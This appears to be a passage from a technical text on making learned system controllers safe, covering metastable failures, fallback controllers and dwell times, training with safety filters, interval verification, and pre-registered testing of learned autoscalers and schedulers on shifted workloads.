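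Retries are the usual example. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any request left unanswered for four steps. If a surge leaves 200 requests in the queue, the server needs almost six steps to clear them, so clients will resend every new request at least once. The load rises to at least 60 requests per step, the queue grows, and the longer wait causes more retries. In the simulation, the system recovered from one surge, but after another the backlog kept growing even though clients were again sending only 30 new requests per step.

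A fallback controller that only adds servers may not stop this. Raising capacity to 50 requests per step would still fall short of the 60 that arrive. The controller has to reduce the load, either by refusing requests or by serving new requests before retries. New requests arrive at only 30 per step, so the original capacity of 35 is enough to answer them promptly, and clients then stop resending them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that serving new requests first can prevent the failure without the delay of making clients wait longer between retries.

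*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and operators reduced the load to recover in more than 55%. One failure at IBM lasted over three days. Metastable failures also accounted for at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, points out that they are rare compared with the faults that cloud systems correct by themselves.

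Operators often accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests per second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. A learned autoscaler may take the same risk without anyone choosing it, because a reward that penalises every server encourages it to keep little spare capacity.

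Learning can also help with recovery. In *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zha and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on existing logs to decide when to refuse requests. They deployed it in a Java compute service and report that it reacted faster than the alternatives, and that no alternative did better on both throughput and the slowest response times. Because such a policy is trained on past overloads, it needs its own simple fallback rule for new kinds of overload.

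### Keeping a way back

A planner can keep the system recoverable by accepting only actions from which it can still reach a safe state. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents such a planner for robots that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. At every step, the planner makes two plans, which must begin with the same action. One continues the task, and the other leads to a recovery set, a set of states where a simple controller can keep the robot safe without the camera. If the monitor raises an alarm after that first action, the robot can follow the rest of the recovery plan.

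In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The planner slowed the drone until it found a safe landing plan on the far side, then let it cross. With another planner, which looked for a landing plan only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road.

The predictive filters described earlier also keep a plan that ends in a safe set. Sinha and colleagues add the requirement that the recovery plan use only measurements that remain reliable when the learned component fails. An autoscaler's fallback controller should likewise not depend on the forecasts or latency metrics that may have caused the policy's errors. It could count arrivals directly or start every server.

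The guarantee also depends on the monitor, which the researchers calibrate with conformal prediction. Suppose they have recorded n failures of the neural network and accept a risk of δ. The probability of missing the first failure in a new run is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + the shift between calibration and operation

With δ = 9% and 99 recorded failures, the first two terms add up to 10%. As with conformal margins, nobody knows the last term in advance.

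The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within six metres of a runway's centre line. Its neural network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake. After calibration on 100 runs, with an accepted risk of 10%, the aircraft stayed within the limit in every test run. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. But the method doesn't allow the aircraft to resume its task after an alarm. A stopped aircraft can wait for help, but a website whose fallback is to keep every server running would waste money after a false alarm until somebody intervened.

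### Handing control back

These systems have very different rules for returning to the policy.

| System | What triggers the switch | What takes over | When the policy returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video player | Novel inputs or disagreement | Buffer rule | No stated rule |
| Load balancer with training wheels | A queue above 100 | Shortest-queue rule | When no queue is above 100 |
| Hamadanian's request duplicator | A queue above 50 | No duplicate requests | When all queues are below 3 |
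| Processor overclocking | Any of four checks fails | Normal speed | When the checks pass |
| Guardrail on LinnOS | Over 5% of reads go to slow drives | Default behaviour | No stated rule |
| Taxiing aircraft | High anomaly score | Braking plan | Never |

If the same threshold triggers both the switch to the fallback controller and the switch back, a queue near 100 can cause constant switching. Hamadanian and colleagues prevented this by using separate thresholds of 50 and 3, but a slower cycle can still occur. Suppose 450 requests arrive per interval at the smaller service and the policy clears only 400 because the workload is unfamiliar. The fallback takes over at a backlog of 800, clears 550 per interval, and returns control to the policy at 200. The backlog then takes 12 intervals to rise and 6 to fall, so the cycle repeats every four and a half minutes. Widening the gap between the thresholds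 would only lengthen the cycle.

The cycle continues because a short queue shows that the fallback controller works, but not whether the policy would. The operator can make the return to the policy depend on the inputs as well, since arrivals stay unusual whichever controller is running. For a queue, an even better test is to replay the arrivals recorded since the switch in a simulated queue that the policy controls. In this example, the simulated backlog would grow by 50 per interval, so the fallback controller would keep running.

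### How long each controller must stay

Switching between controllers can make a loop unstable even if each one is stable by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a related problem at a large gaming platform, where components that were each acting to restore stability disturbed one another, and the number of active servers kept oscillating.

The website's autoscaler shows how this can happen. With a telemetry lag of two intervals, it is stable for any loop gain between 0 and 0.618. Suppose the policy has a gain of 0.6 and the fallback controller has a gain of 0.01, so both are stable, but an oversensitive monitor keeps switching between them, running the policy for four intervals and then the fallback controller for two.

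If the backlog has been 100 above its target for a while, the policy takes it to 40 above, then to 20, 80 and 104 below. The policy would bring the backlog to 44 below in the next two intervals if it stayed in control, but the fallback controller takes over, barely reacts, and leaves it at 103 below. When the policy returns, all its old readings are far below target, so it overcorrects again, and six intervals later the backlog is 107 above target. The deviation grows by about 3.7% every six intervals and doubles in about half an hour.

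Keeping each controller active for a minimum time, called the dwell time, can prevent this. To derive the dwell time, let V measure the size of a deviation, as in the stability certificates described earlier. Each controller has its own V, which shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−λ) per interval while that controller runs. A switch changes the measure but not the state, and the new V may be up to μ times the old one. For example, let x be the deviation in the backlog and y the deviation in the number of servers, in suitable units. If one controller has V = x² + 4y² and the other has V = 4x² + y², then μ = 4.

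After a stay of τ intervals and one switch, V is at most

μ e^(−λτ)

times its earlier value. This factor is below 1, so that deviations die out despite the switching, if

τ > ln(μ) / λ

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.1 per interval, the dwell time is 1.386/0.1 ≈ 14 intervals, or three and a half minutes. The two controllers in the unstable example both correct deviations slowly, so λ is at most about 0.017. Even if μ were only 4, they would need a dwell time of more than 80 intervals, or 20 minutes.

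The formula gives a sufficient time, but many loops tolerate faster switching. If the engineer can find a single V that shrinks under both controllers, then μ = 1, so ln(μ) = 0 and no minimum stay is needed. With the matrix method described earlier, the engineer searches for one matrix P that works for both controllers.

A dwell time must never delay a switch to the fallback controller in an emergency. The operator can apply it only to the switch back, keeping the fallback controller active long enough to offset the growth in V from both switches. V may grow by a factor of μ at each switch, so the fallback controller must stay active for more than 2 ln(μ)/λ, which is 28 intervals, or seven minutes, in the example.

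Even this assumes that V doesn't grow while the policy runs, but it may grow after a workload shift. Suppose V grows by 5% per interval for 20 intervals before the monitor reacts. That adds about 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the exponent, so the fallback controller must run for (2.77 + 1)/0.1 ≈ 38 intervals. If the policy fails again soon after every return, the operator should disable automatic returns and keep the fallback controller running until someone has found the cause.

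## Training and verifying the policy before deployment

Safety filters and fallback controllers limit the damage a bad policy can do. Before deployment, engineers can also improve the policy by training it together with its filter, and they can prove some properties of its responses.

Even behind a sound filter, a policy that seldom needs correcting is preferable. At the smaller service, a policy that always proposed too few removals relied on the cap rule to limit the backlog, which settled at 950, just below the cap of 1,000. A policy that holds the backlog at 650 never triggers that rule. The filter guarantees nothing in an interval when arrivals exceed the envelope of 500, so staying under the cap then depends on how much room the policy has left below it. If 600 requests arrive in one interval instead of the usual 450, the backlog rises from 950 to 1,100 under the first policy, but only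 from 650 to 800 under the second.

A low intervention rate during normal operation also makes workload shifts easier to detect. If the filter normally changes 1% of actions, a rise to 30% suggests a shift. The rate may not change after a shift if the filter was already changing nearly every action.

### Training with the filter on

An engineer can train a policy alone and add the filter at deployment, or keep the filter on during training so that the policy learns with the filter it will run with. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compares the two approaches on a simulated drone. The policy, trained with PPO, had five seconds to fly the drone in a figure of eight whose outer edges lay just outside the permitted area, and a predictive filter kept the drone inside. When the filter was on during training, each training run started from a state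 that the filter could certify as safe, and every correction lowered the reward by a weight times the square of the correction's size. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Filter off, penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter on, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
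| Filter on, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

Policies trained without the filter lost reward once it was switched on. With a weak correction penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter, and its score fell from 213 to 11 when the researchers removed it. A penalty weight of 10 prevented this on average, though scores without the filter then varied widely. That weight gave up only three points compared with the best result, which is a small loss if the filter might ever fail or find no safe action.

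The gain in reward from training with the filter is less certain. The best score of 214 is only four points above that of a policy trained with a plain penalty for breaking limits, and scores varied by about 14 points. On a real drone, the corresponding scores were 316 and 312 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from teaching the policy where the limits are, by either method. The filter did nearly eliminate violations during training, a clear advantage that matters more for a drone than for an autoscaler that learns in a simulator. However, it made each training step take about five times as long in the simulated test.

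Without a correction penalty, proposals that the filter changes to the same action earn the same reward. If the filter requires at least 520 removals, for example, proposals of 120 and 500 both become 520 and produce the same backlog, so training does not favour 500. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A penalty on the square of the correction is 400 times as large for 120 as for 500, and training with it moves the policy towards 520. The penalty also changes what the policy optimises, which may explain why the drone's score fell at a weight of 100.

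Markgraf and colleagues also compare treating the filter as part of the plant, which leaves the training algorithm unchanged, with treating it as the last layer of the policy, which lets training calculate how each proposal affects the executed action. They prove that both designs have the same best achievable reward. In their tests, aliasing did more harm when the filter was the last layer, because small changes to a proposal in the direction of the correction then have no effect. With suitable penalties, the last-layer design matched or beat the other in a range of tasks. Treating the filter as part of the plant is simpler for an autoscaler, since it works with any reinforcement learning program.

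### When filtering costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not lower the reward a policy can reach, even though it forbids some actions. Their argument starts from the largest safe region, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter allows any action that is certain to keep the plant in this region and replaces any other action with one that keeps it there.

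No policy can leave the region while such a filter runs, so every filtered policy is safe. A policy that already takes only safe actions never triggers the filter, so it gets the same reward as it would without it. The best policy in the filtered system therefore gets as much reward as the best safe policy. If training produces a policy within ε of the best reward in the filtered system, that policy is also within ε of the best safe policy's reward. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered system, because the filtered system is itself a Markov decision process.

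The proof has several conditions, which a queue meets only in part:

- The filter must be perfect. The cap rule is, provided that 500 requests really can arrive and capacity can change at once, because it intervenes only when the worst case would break the cap. The drift condition is stricter, so it rules out some safe policies that might use fewer servers.
- Training must start in the safe region, and rewards must be bounded. A simulator can easily arrange both.
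- The plant, the workload's probabilities and the reward must not change over time. A workload shift violates this.
- The same filter must run in training and in operation. An envelope based on recent traffic or an adaptive margin changes the filter, perhaps every day.

The theorem also does not cover how long training takes. It removes one reason not to train with a filter, but it does not guarantee good performance after a workload shift.

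In experiments with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues used a filter that tested a learned fallback controller before each action. Training caused no violations on either of two tasks, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered policy and of a standard method that limits the expected number of violations. The filter only approximated a perfect one, which suggests that the result tolerates some imperfection. But the walls and obstacles never moved, so these tests involved no shift.

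If the filter relies on a fallback controller, the reward depends on how good that controller is. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy can be optimal only among those that the fallback controller certifies. In the earlier example, a service whose capacity has fallen to 400 requests per interval can recover from a backlog of up to 800 if new servers start within two intervals. If they need three, the limit falls to 700, and the filter must also keep the policy out of states with backlogs between 700 and 800. Yun and colleagues therefore first train the fallback controller to recover from as many states as possible, then train the policy.

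All of this requires a model of the plant. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the model, the filter and the policy together in repeated rounds. The filter keeps the system away from states where the model is uncertain, so it is strict at first and loosens as data accumulate. On two simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with other recent methods.

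### SAFTER and the effect of new maps

The drone's score of 11 shows that a policy can learn to rely on its filter. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, report the opposite outcome. They trained a policy to steer a simulated four-legged robot past obstacles to a goal. Before each action, the filter predicted whether the robot could still stop without a collision. For each of 20 future moments, it checked the robot's distance to the obstacle points found by 120 laser beams. It then combined the resulting 2,400 conditions with several others into one inequality, which a formula can solve without an optimiser. Training evaluated the action the robot executed and took into account how the filter had changed the policy's proposed action.

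On the training maps, a robot running SAFTER's policy reached its goal in 95.1% of runs without the filter and 99.7% with it. A policy trained with a filter that checked only the current clearance reached the goal in 76.6% of runs without its filter and 90.1% with it. SAFTER's policy had therefore learned most of the safe behaviour itself.

Cinun and Hu then kept the filter on and tried three new maps, each less similar to the training maps than the one before. They also removed parts of the training method to see which ones mattered.

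| Training method | Slightly different map | Moderately different map | Very different map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| No penalty for corrections | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Filter's effect left out of the policy's gradient | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |

The last row shows the largest effect. If training ignores the filter when calculating how to change a proposal, it may keep pushing the policy towards actions that the filter will never allow. The penalty for corrections slightly improved performance on the map most like the training maps but reduced it by 15 percentage points on the least similar one. An engineer who wants a low intervention rate should therefore choose the penalty's weight by testing on both familiar and unfamiliar workloads.

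The filter did not keep the robot safe on the hardest map, where 38.6% of SAFTER's runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary. SAFTER's safety theorem assumes continuous control of a simplified robot, while the real policy acted ten times a second on laser readings. On a physical robot, SAFTER succeeded in 73% of 30 trials on one layout and 77% of 30 trials on another.

### Interval verification by hand

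Tests like these only sample a policy's behaviour, while a verifier bounds the output for every input in a chosen range. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input and activation in the network with an interval.

Consider a single unit that computes relu(2x − y), where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. For an autoscaler, x might be a scaled backlog, y the number of servers already starting, and the output the number of servers to add. The calculation runs as follows:

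1. 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. −y lies between −0.3 and −0.1.
3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts 2x − y between 0.5 and 1.1.
4. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output also lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

If the output must not exceed 1, this unit can violate the limit by 0.1, since x = 0.6 and y = 0.1 give an output of exactly 1.1. If the limit were 1.2, the four steps would prove that no input in the range can exceed it.

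The bounds become too wide in deeper networks. Suppose a second unit computes relu(2x), which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer subtracts it from the first unit's output. Interval arithmetic gives a result between 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. The two 2x terms actually cancel and leave −y, which lies between −0.3 and −0.1. The calculated interval is five times as wide as the true one because it combines a low x in one unit with a high x in the other, even though x has the same value in both. Every further layer can repeat this error on intervals that are already too wide. A calculated interval within the limit still proves that the output stays within it, but the output may also be safe when the interval extends past the limit.

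Cutting the input range into slices and checking each one separately reduces the error. With five slices of x, the calculated width in this example falls from 1 to 0.36, and with 50 it falls to 0.216, close to the true width of 0.2. The number of checks rises quickly with the number of inputs, since five slices of each of four inputs make 625 combinations.

### A learned correction to a classical controller

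An engineer can also limit a policy by construction, with no verifier at all. Orca, a congestion controller from 2020, does this by combining a neural network with TCP Cubic, a standard hand-written controller. Cubic calculates the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit before it must wait for acknowledgements. At regular intervals, the network chooses a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca sets

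window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The factor ranges from 1/4 at a = −1 to 4 at a = 1. If Cubic's value is 100 packets, the result must lie between 25 and 400, whatever the network has learned and whatever inputs it receives.

Performance can still be poor within a factor of four, because a quarter of the right window uses only about a quarter of an uncongested link. The bound also applies to each correction separately. If Cubic continued from the corrected window without growing in between, three fourfold cuts in a row would reduce a window of 400 packets to about 6.

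For an autoscaler, the stability margin can determine the bound. Suppose a policy scales the correction from a hand-written rule by some factor, and the rule has a loop gain of 0.4 and a lag of one interval. With Orca's range, the gain could reach 1.6, which is above the stability limit of 1. Limiting the factor to between 0.1 and 1.9 keeps the correction to a deviation e between 0.04e and 0.76e. The small-gain test described earlier certifies that range, even if the factor changes in every interval. Any network can then choose the factor without making the loop unstable, as long as the plant model is right.

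### Rewarding closeness to a proof

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports two failures that Orca's bound did not prevent. On one test link, with random errors of up to 5% added to its queueing delay measurements, Orca kept the window small despite low delays and left much of the capacity unused. On another link, without any added noise, Cubic suggested a window above 100, and Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50.

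C3 retrains Orca with a verifier in the training loop. Yang and colleagues chose two properties to verify. The performance property requires that the window not grow when recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, and not shrink when they have all been in the bottom quarter. The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

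The verifier calculates an interval for the possible change in the window and scores the policy by the share of that interval that the property permits. A pass-or-fail score would teach the policy little, because early in training it almost always fails. Suppose delays are low, so the window must not shrink, and the verifier finds that the change lies between −2 and +8 packets. The property permits the part from 0 to 8, so the score is 0.8. An interval from 0 to 8 scores 1, which amounts to a proof that the property holds. An interval entirely outside the permitted range scores 0 however far away it is, so the score can't guide the policy until part of the interval is permitted. In the best version, this score made up a quarter of the reward, and Orca's usual mix of throughput, delay and loss made up the rest.

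During training, the verifier treats only the delay as an interval, which it splits into five slices, and uses the observed values for all other inputs. Even so, training ran at about a fifth of Orca's speed. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca in the usual way, its ordinary reward rose but its score for the performance property fell, so more training alone would not have fixed the problem.

The tests used 18 artificial traces of link capacity and four recorded ones, some from mobile networks. At each time step, the verifier checked 50 slices of the delay range. C3 satisfied the performance property on every slice in 50–66% of steps for high delays and 62–71% for low delays, roughly two to six times as often as Orca. For robustness, C3 had a full proof in 44–70% of steps, and Orca in fewer than 5%. C3 is therefore much closer to being verified than Orca, but many of its steps still lack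 a full proof.

Actual performance improved as well. With noisy delay readings, Orca's use of the link fell by up to 18%, and C3's by at most 2%. The version trained for the performance property had a 95th-percentile delay 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. It used slightly more of the available capacity than Orca with small buffers, but 7.5% less on the recorded traces with large buffers. Its 95th-percentile delay was also 13–84% lower than Cubic's, and it used 2–7% more of the link than Vegas, a hand-written controller that responds to delay. A larger weight on the proof score reduced delays further but left more capacity idle.

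These numbers come from the first version of the work. A later version renames the system *Canopy* and keeps the central idea of using a verifier's score in training.

### From one decision to the whole loop

Each of C3's proofs covers a single decision and holds for a range of delays. Throughput, packet loss and the other readings are fixed at the values observed in that step, so the proof doesn't apply to a link with different readings. Yang and colleagues note that C3 doesn't support properties of whole sequences of actions, which would require a model of the network.

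A controller can pass such a test on every input and still oscillate, as the autoscaler limited to between 80 and 120 servers does. It runs at least the 100 servers that demand requires whenever its backlog reading is above target, and at most 100 whenever the reading is below. Its response is always in the right direction, but the lag still produces the limit cycle described earlier.

To cover the loop over time, the engineer must also pass the intervals through the plant model, where the same error accumulates. In the loop without lag, for example, each deviation e becomes e − 0.5e. If e starts between −100 and 100, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and puts the next deviation between −150 and 150. After five steps the bound has grown to ±759, while the true deviation is at most about 3. The matrix certificates described earlier, including those that Junnarkar and colleagues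 enforced during training, avoid this because they account for how the policy's output depends on the plant's state. When the policy is too large or the plant too irregular for such a certificate, the engineer has to simulate the closed loop and should search for the workloads that make it perform worst.

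## Testing the controller on shifted workloads

A closed-loop test runs the policy, its safety filter and the plant together on workloads unlike the training data. The result can depend more on the test set-up than on the policy, so the engineer should settle the set-up before the first run.

### A plan written before the first run

The non-learned controller against which an engineer measures a policy is the comparator. It should be the controller that the operator would otherwise run. For an autoscaler, that usually means the Kubernetes rule with its tolerance and its stabilization window. The test then has six steps:

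1. Tune the comparator on the policy's training workload, and give it the same telemetry, server limits and safety filter as the policy.
2. Write down the shifts to test, their sizes, the measures and the result that would count as a failure.
3. Run both controllers without any shift and check that they perform as expected.
4. Increase each shift in steps, from zero to beyond the worst that the operator expects. Include combinations, such as the grid of gains and lags described earlier.
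5. Run both controllers on the same arrivals, and repeat this with at least 30 different arrival sequences.
6. Report limit violations, intervention rate, oscillation and cost separately for every size of shift.

For the website, the engineer might scale arrivals by factors from 0.5 to 1.8 and the work per request by factors from 0.67 to 1.5, and raise the telemetry lag from zero to four intervals.

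Using the same arrivals for both controllers makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the cost of a run varies between arrival sequences with a standard deviation of 100, and the two controllers' costs on the same sequence have a correlation of 0.9. With 30 separate runs for each controller, the difference in average cost has a standard error of 100 × √(2/30) ≈ 26. With 30 pairs of runs, the standard error is 100 × √(2 × 0.1/30) ≈ 8. If users retry slow requests, the engineer should keep only the first attempts the same and let the retries depend on each controller's response times.

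Writing the plan first prevents the engineer from choosing the most favorable comparison afterwards. Nine independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5%. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

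### Three learned systems and nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues ran pre-registered tests of this kind on three influential learned systems: DeepRM, which allocates a cluster's resources to jobs; Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another; and a container autoscaler they call Rossi, after the first author of its paper. They tested each system with out-of-date observations, a heavier-tailed workload, and small observation errors designed to change the policy's decisions.

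Each of the nine predictions was that the learned system would do worse than the strongest non-learned comparator in its released code. The researchers specified the comparator, measure, disturbance and statistical test for each prediction in a timestamped document, then ran 30 pairs. The table shows the learned system's average lead, so a negative number means the comparator did better. The second Rossi row comes from a separate test against a controller equivalent to the Kubernetes autoscaler.

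| System and measure | No disturbance | Lag | Heavier tail | Altered observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, job slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Rossi against Kubernetes equivalent, cost | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |
| Decima, job completion time | +3.0% | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed because the learned system stayed ahead of its comparator. The two that came true both concern Rossi, which was already behind without any disturbance.

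These results don't show that learned controllers tolerate such disturbances. Rossi's comparator was a plain threshold rule. A ten-second lag drove that rule into the limit cycle described earlier, with load repeatedly reaching about three times capacity. Under the same lag, Rossi's lead was 965 cost units over the threshold rule but 23 over the Kubernetes equivalent. The researchers tried eight settings of the Kubernetes equivalent, and Rossi kept a lead under lag in only three. The largest of those leads was 62 cost units.

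DeepRM's lead under lag also came partly from the test setup. The packing rule it was compared with did nothing in 68.6% of the steps because the simulator discarded the rule's out-of-date actions. When the researchers replaced a discarded action with the first job that fitted, the lead shrank by 63%.

Decima held up better, and it also beat a stronger scheduler that the researchers wrote themselves, both without disturbances and under all three. But its published 21% lead was measured on a 25-machine cluster against tuned baselines that the released code does not include. In the released simulator, it led the best baseline provided by 3.0%.

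### Results that change with the size of the shift

For Rossi, the heavier-tail test changed service times from an exponential to a Pareto distribution. Rossi's cost rose by 20 units relative to the threshold rule and by 21 relative to the Kubernetes equivalent. Since the choice of comparator hardly mattered, Rossi is probably somewhat more sensitive to long service times than either. Lag changed the cost difference by 1,051 units with the threshold rule and 55 with the Kubernetes equivalent, mainly because the threshold rule's performance collapsed. An engineer should therefore report how much each controller's own performance changes, as well as which one is ahead.

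In the tail results for the other two systems, DeepRM's lead grew, but Decima's average lead came from a few runs with very large differences. Decima won only 16 of 30 pairs.

Testing at only one disturbance size can also mislead. Decima finished jobs sooner than its comparator in all 30 pairs at the main lag setting, but at a quarter of that setting the comparator won 24 of 30 pairs, and the average difference was 13,305 time units in the comparator's favour. The researchers found no error in the lag generator. Each setting used a new random disturbance, so the results do not trace a smooth curve. For Rossi, the threshold rule remained competitive at lags of up to two seconds but collapsed at lags of five seconds or more, so a test at two seconds would have missed its main weakness.

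The result also depends on whether the policy keeps learning during the test. Rossi normally updates its table of values as it runs. When the researchers froze the table, Rossi's cost without disturbances rose from 204 to 609, and under lag it went from 965 units ahead of the threshold rule to 234 behind. An operator who plans to freeze a policy before deployment should test it frozen. If the policy will keep learning, every run should start from the same saved copy, so that what it learns on one test workload does not affect its results on the next.

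The simulators model queues, arrivals and the packing of jobs, but they leave out contention between programs, very short bursts and irregular scheduling delays. Khilji and colleagues argue that these omissions matter less for their results because both controllers faced the same simulated conditions. That makes the comparison fair inside the simulator, but the ranking could change in production if contention harmed one controller more than the other. Two of the three systems share authors, so the three are a narrow sample of learned controllers.

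### Keeping the measures separate

Rossi's cost combines missed service targets, resources and configuration changes, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The low weight on changes means that the cost barely reflects a large difference in how often the controllers reconfigure the system. Without disturbances, Rossi changed the configuration about 1,500 times per test window and the threshold rule 56 times. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 would increase the threshold rule's advantage from 99 cost units to 487. The threshold rule won at every weight the researchers tried, but the size of its lead depended heavily on a weight chosen for the original system.

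Measuring cost and violations separately lets an operator weigh one against the other. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of learned autoscaler on one simulated workload and tested them on that workload and five others. They compared the autoscalers with the Kubernetes rule at a target of 70% processor use. The Kubernetes rule was the cheapest on all six workloads, excluding policies that failed badly. On bursty traffic, the policy trained with PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more.

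Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a violation costs and on how many violations the Kubernetes rule would have with the same budget. Lowering the rule's target to about 56% would raise its cost by roughly 24% and might prevent as many violations, but the study tested only one target. During a sudden traffic spike, the rule had fewer violations on average than any learned policy. The simulated latency depended only on the current requests per replica, so no backlog carried over between steps, which favours controllers that respond late.

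To measure oscillation, the engineer can report churn beyond what demand required and the size and period of any swings that continue under constant arrivals. The engineer should count violations separately for intervals when arrivals stayed within the workload envelope and intervals when they left it. A violation within the envelope means that one of the filter's other assumptions failed or that its requirements were infeasible, while a violation outside it may have been unavoidable.

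### Logging proposed and executed actions

A safety filter can make a bad policy look good. In the earlier example, the policy always proposed 120 removals. Once the backlog has settled, a log of only the executed actions would show a controller that follows demand perfectly. A reader would also need the proposals to see that the filter was adding 330 removals in every interval.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends recording proposed and executed actions separately for this reason. It also warns that raising an alarm's threshold just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

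For every interval, an autoscaler's log should contain:

- the observation that the policy received and its age;
- the number of servers that the policy proposed;
- the number ordered after filtering, and which rule changed it;
- the number of servers that actually ran and the requests they cleared;
- the breach flag and any report of infeasibility.

The engineer should also simulate the same arrivals with the filter off. The proposals made with the filter on don't show how the policy would have behaved without it, because each correction changes the next backlog the policy receives. If the backlog grows without limit in the unfiltered run, service depends on the filter, and the operator should know this before deployment.

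### Searching for avoidable failures

A fixed plan covers only the shifts that somebody thought of, so the engineer can add an automatic search for bad workloads. Searching for the highest cost tends to find outages in which every controller fails. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search instead for the largest regret:

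regret = reward of the best available alternative − reward of the policy

Suppose that in an outage the policy's cost is 910 and the best alternative's is 900. In a mild surge, the policy's cost is 160 and the best alternative's is 100. If reward is negative cost, the policy's regret is 10 in the outage and 60 in the surge, so the search picks the surge.

The ReGuard system uses a second learned policy to generate the workload one step at a time. After each step, it runs the policy under test and several established controllers in separate copies of the same conditions, then rewards the generator according to the tested policy's regret. The operator sets limits on the search, such as a maximum packet loss or arrival rate. For an autoscaler, one search could stay within the workload envelope and another could exceed it by a stated amount.

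The researchers tested Sage, a congestion controller; Park, a load balancer; and Pensieve, the video player's policy described earlier. The gaps in this table are the share of achievable performance that each policy lost, except for Pensieve's gaps, which are base-10 logarithms of the loss in video quality.

| Policy | Ordinary traces | Best other search | ReGuard | After three rounds of repair |
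|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 1.24 |

The failures had recognisable causes. When a link's capacity dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to regain half its original size. BBR, a hand-written controller, took 50 milliseconds. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server on shifted workloads, compared with 6% on ordinary ones, even though at least one fast server was idle in 98% of steps.

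The regret ReGuard finds is provably within ε + δ of the largest possible regret, where ε is the search's own shortfall and δ is how far the reference controllers fall below the best possible controller on the worst workload. Nobody knows either number for a real system. In practice, the search therefore gives only a lower bound on the largest regret, and a small result does not rule out larger regret on workloads it did not try.

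Some of the measured regret also reflects information that no real controller has, so the "achievable" performance may not be achievable in practice. ReGuard runs several controllers on each workload and then selects the best, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. Pensieve's reference is even calculated using the network speed for the next few pieces of video.

### Repairing the policy without retraining

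ReGuard turns the failures into simple rules. It compares the policy's actions with those of the more successful controller and labels each risky state "back off" or "push harder". It then learns conditions that identify such states, using thresholds taken from ordinary traffic. For an autoscaler, a rule might add two servers when the backlog is above its usual 95th percentile and the number of servers is below its 25th. If no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the policy's action unchanged.

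After one round, the rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve and 80% for Sage on the workloads that ReGuard found. The paper gives 79% for Park, but the gaps it lists, 0.335 before and 0.091 after, imply a 73% reduction. Performance on ordinary traces improved slightly. In later rounds, ReGuard searched for new failures of the protected policy and relearned the rules from all the examples. The last column of the table shows the gaps that remained. Park's repair started from a gap of 33.5% instead of 43.5%.

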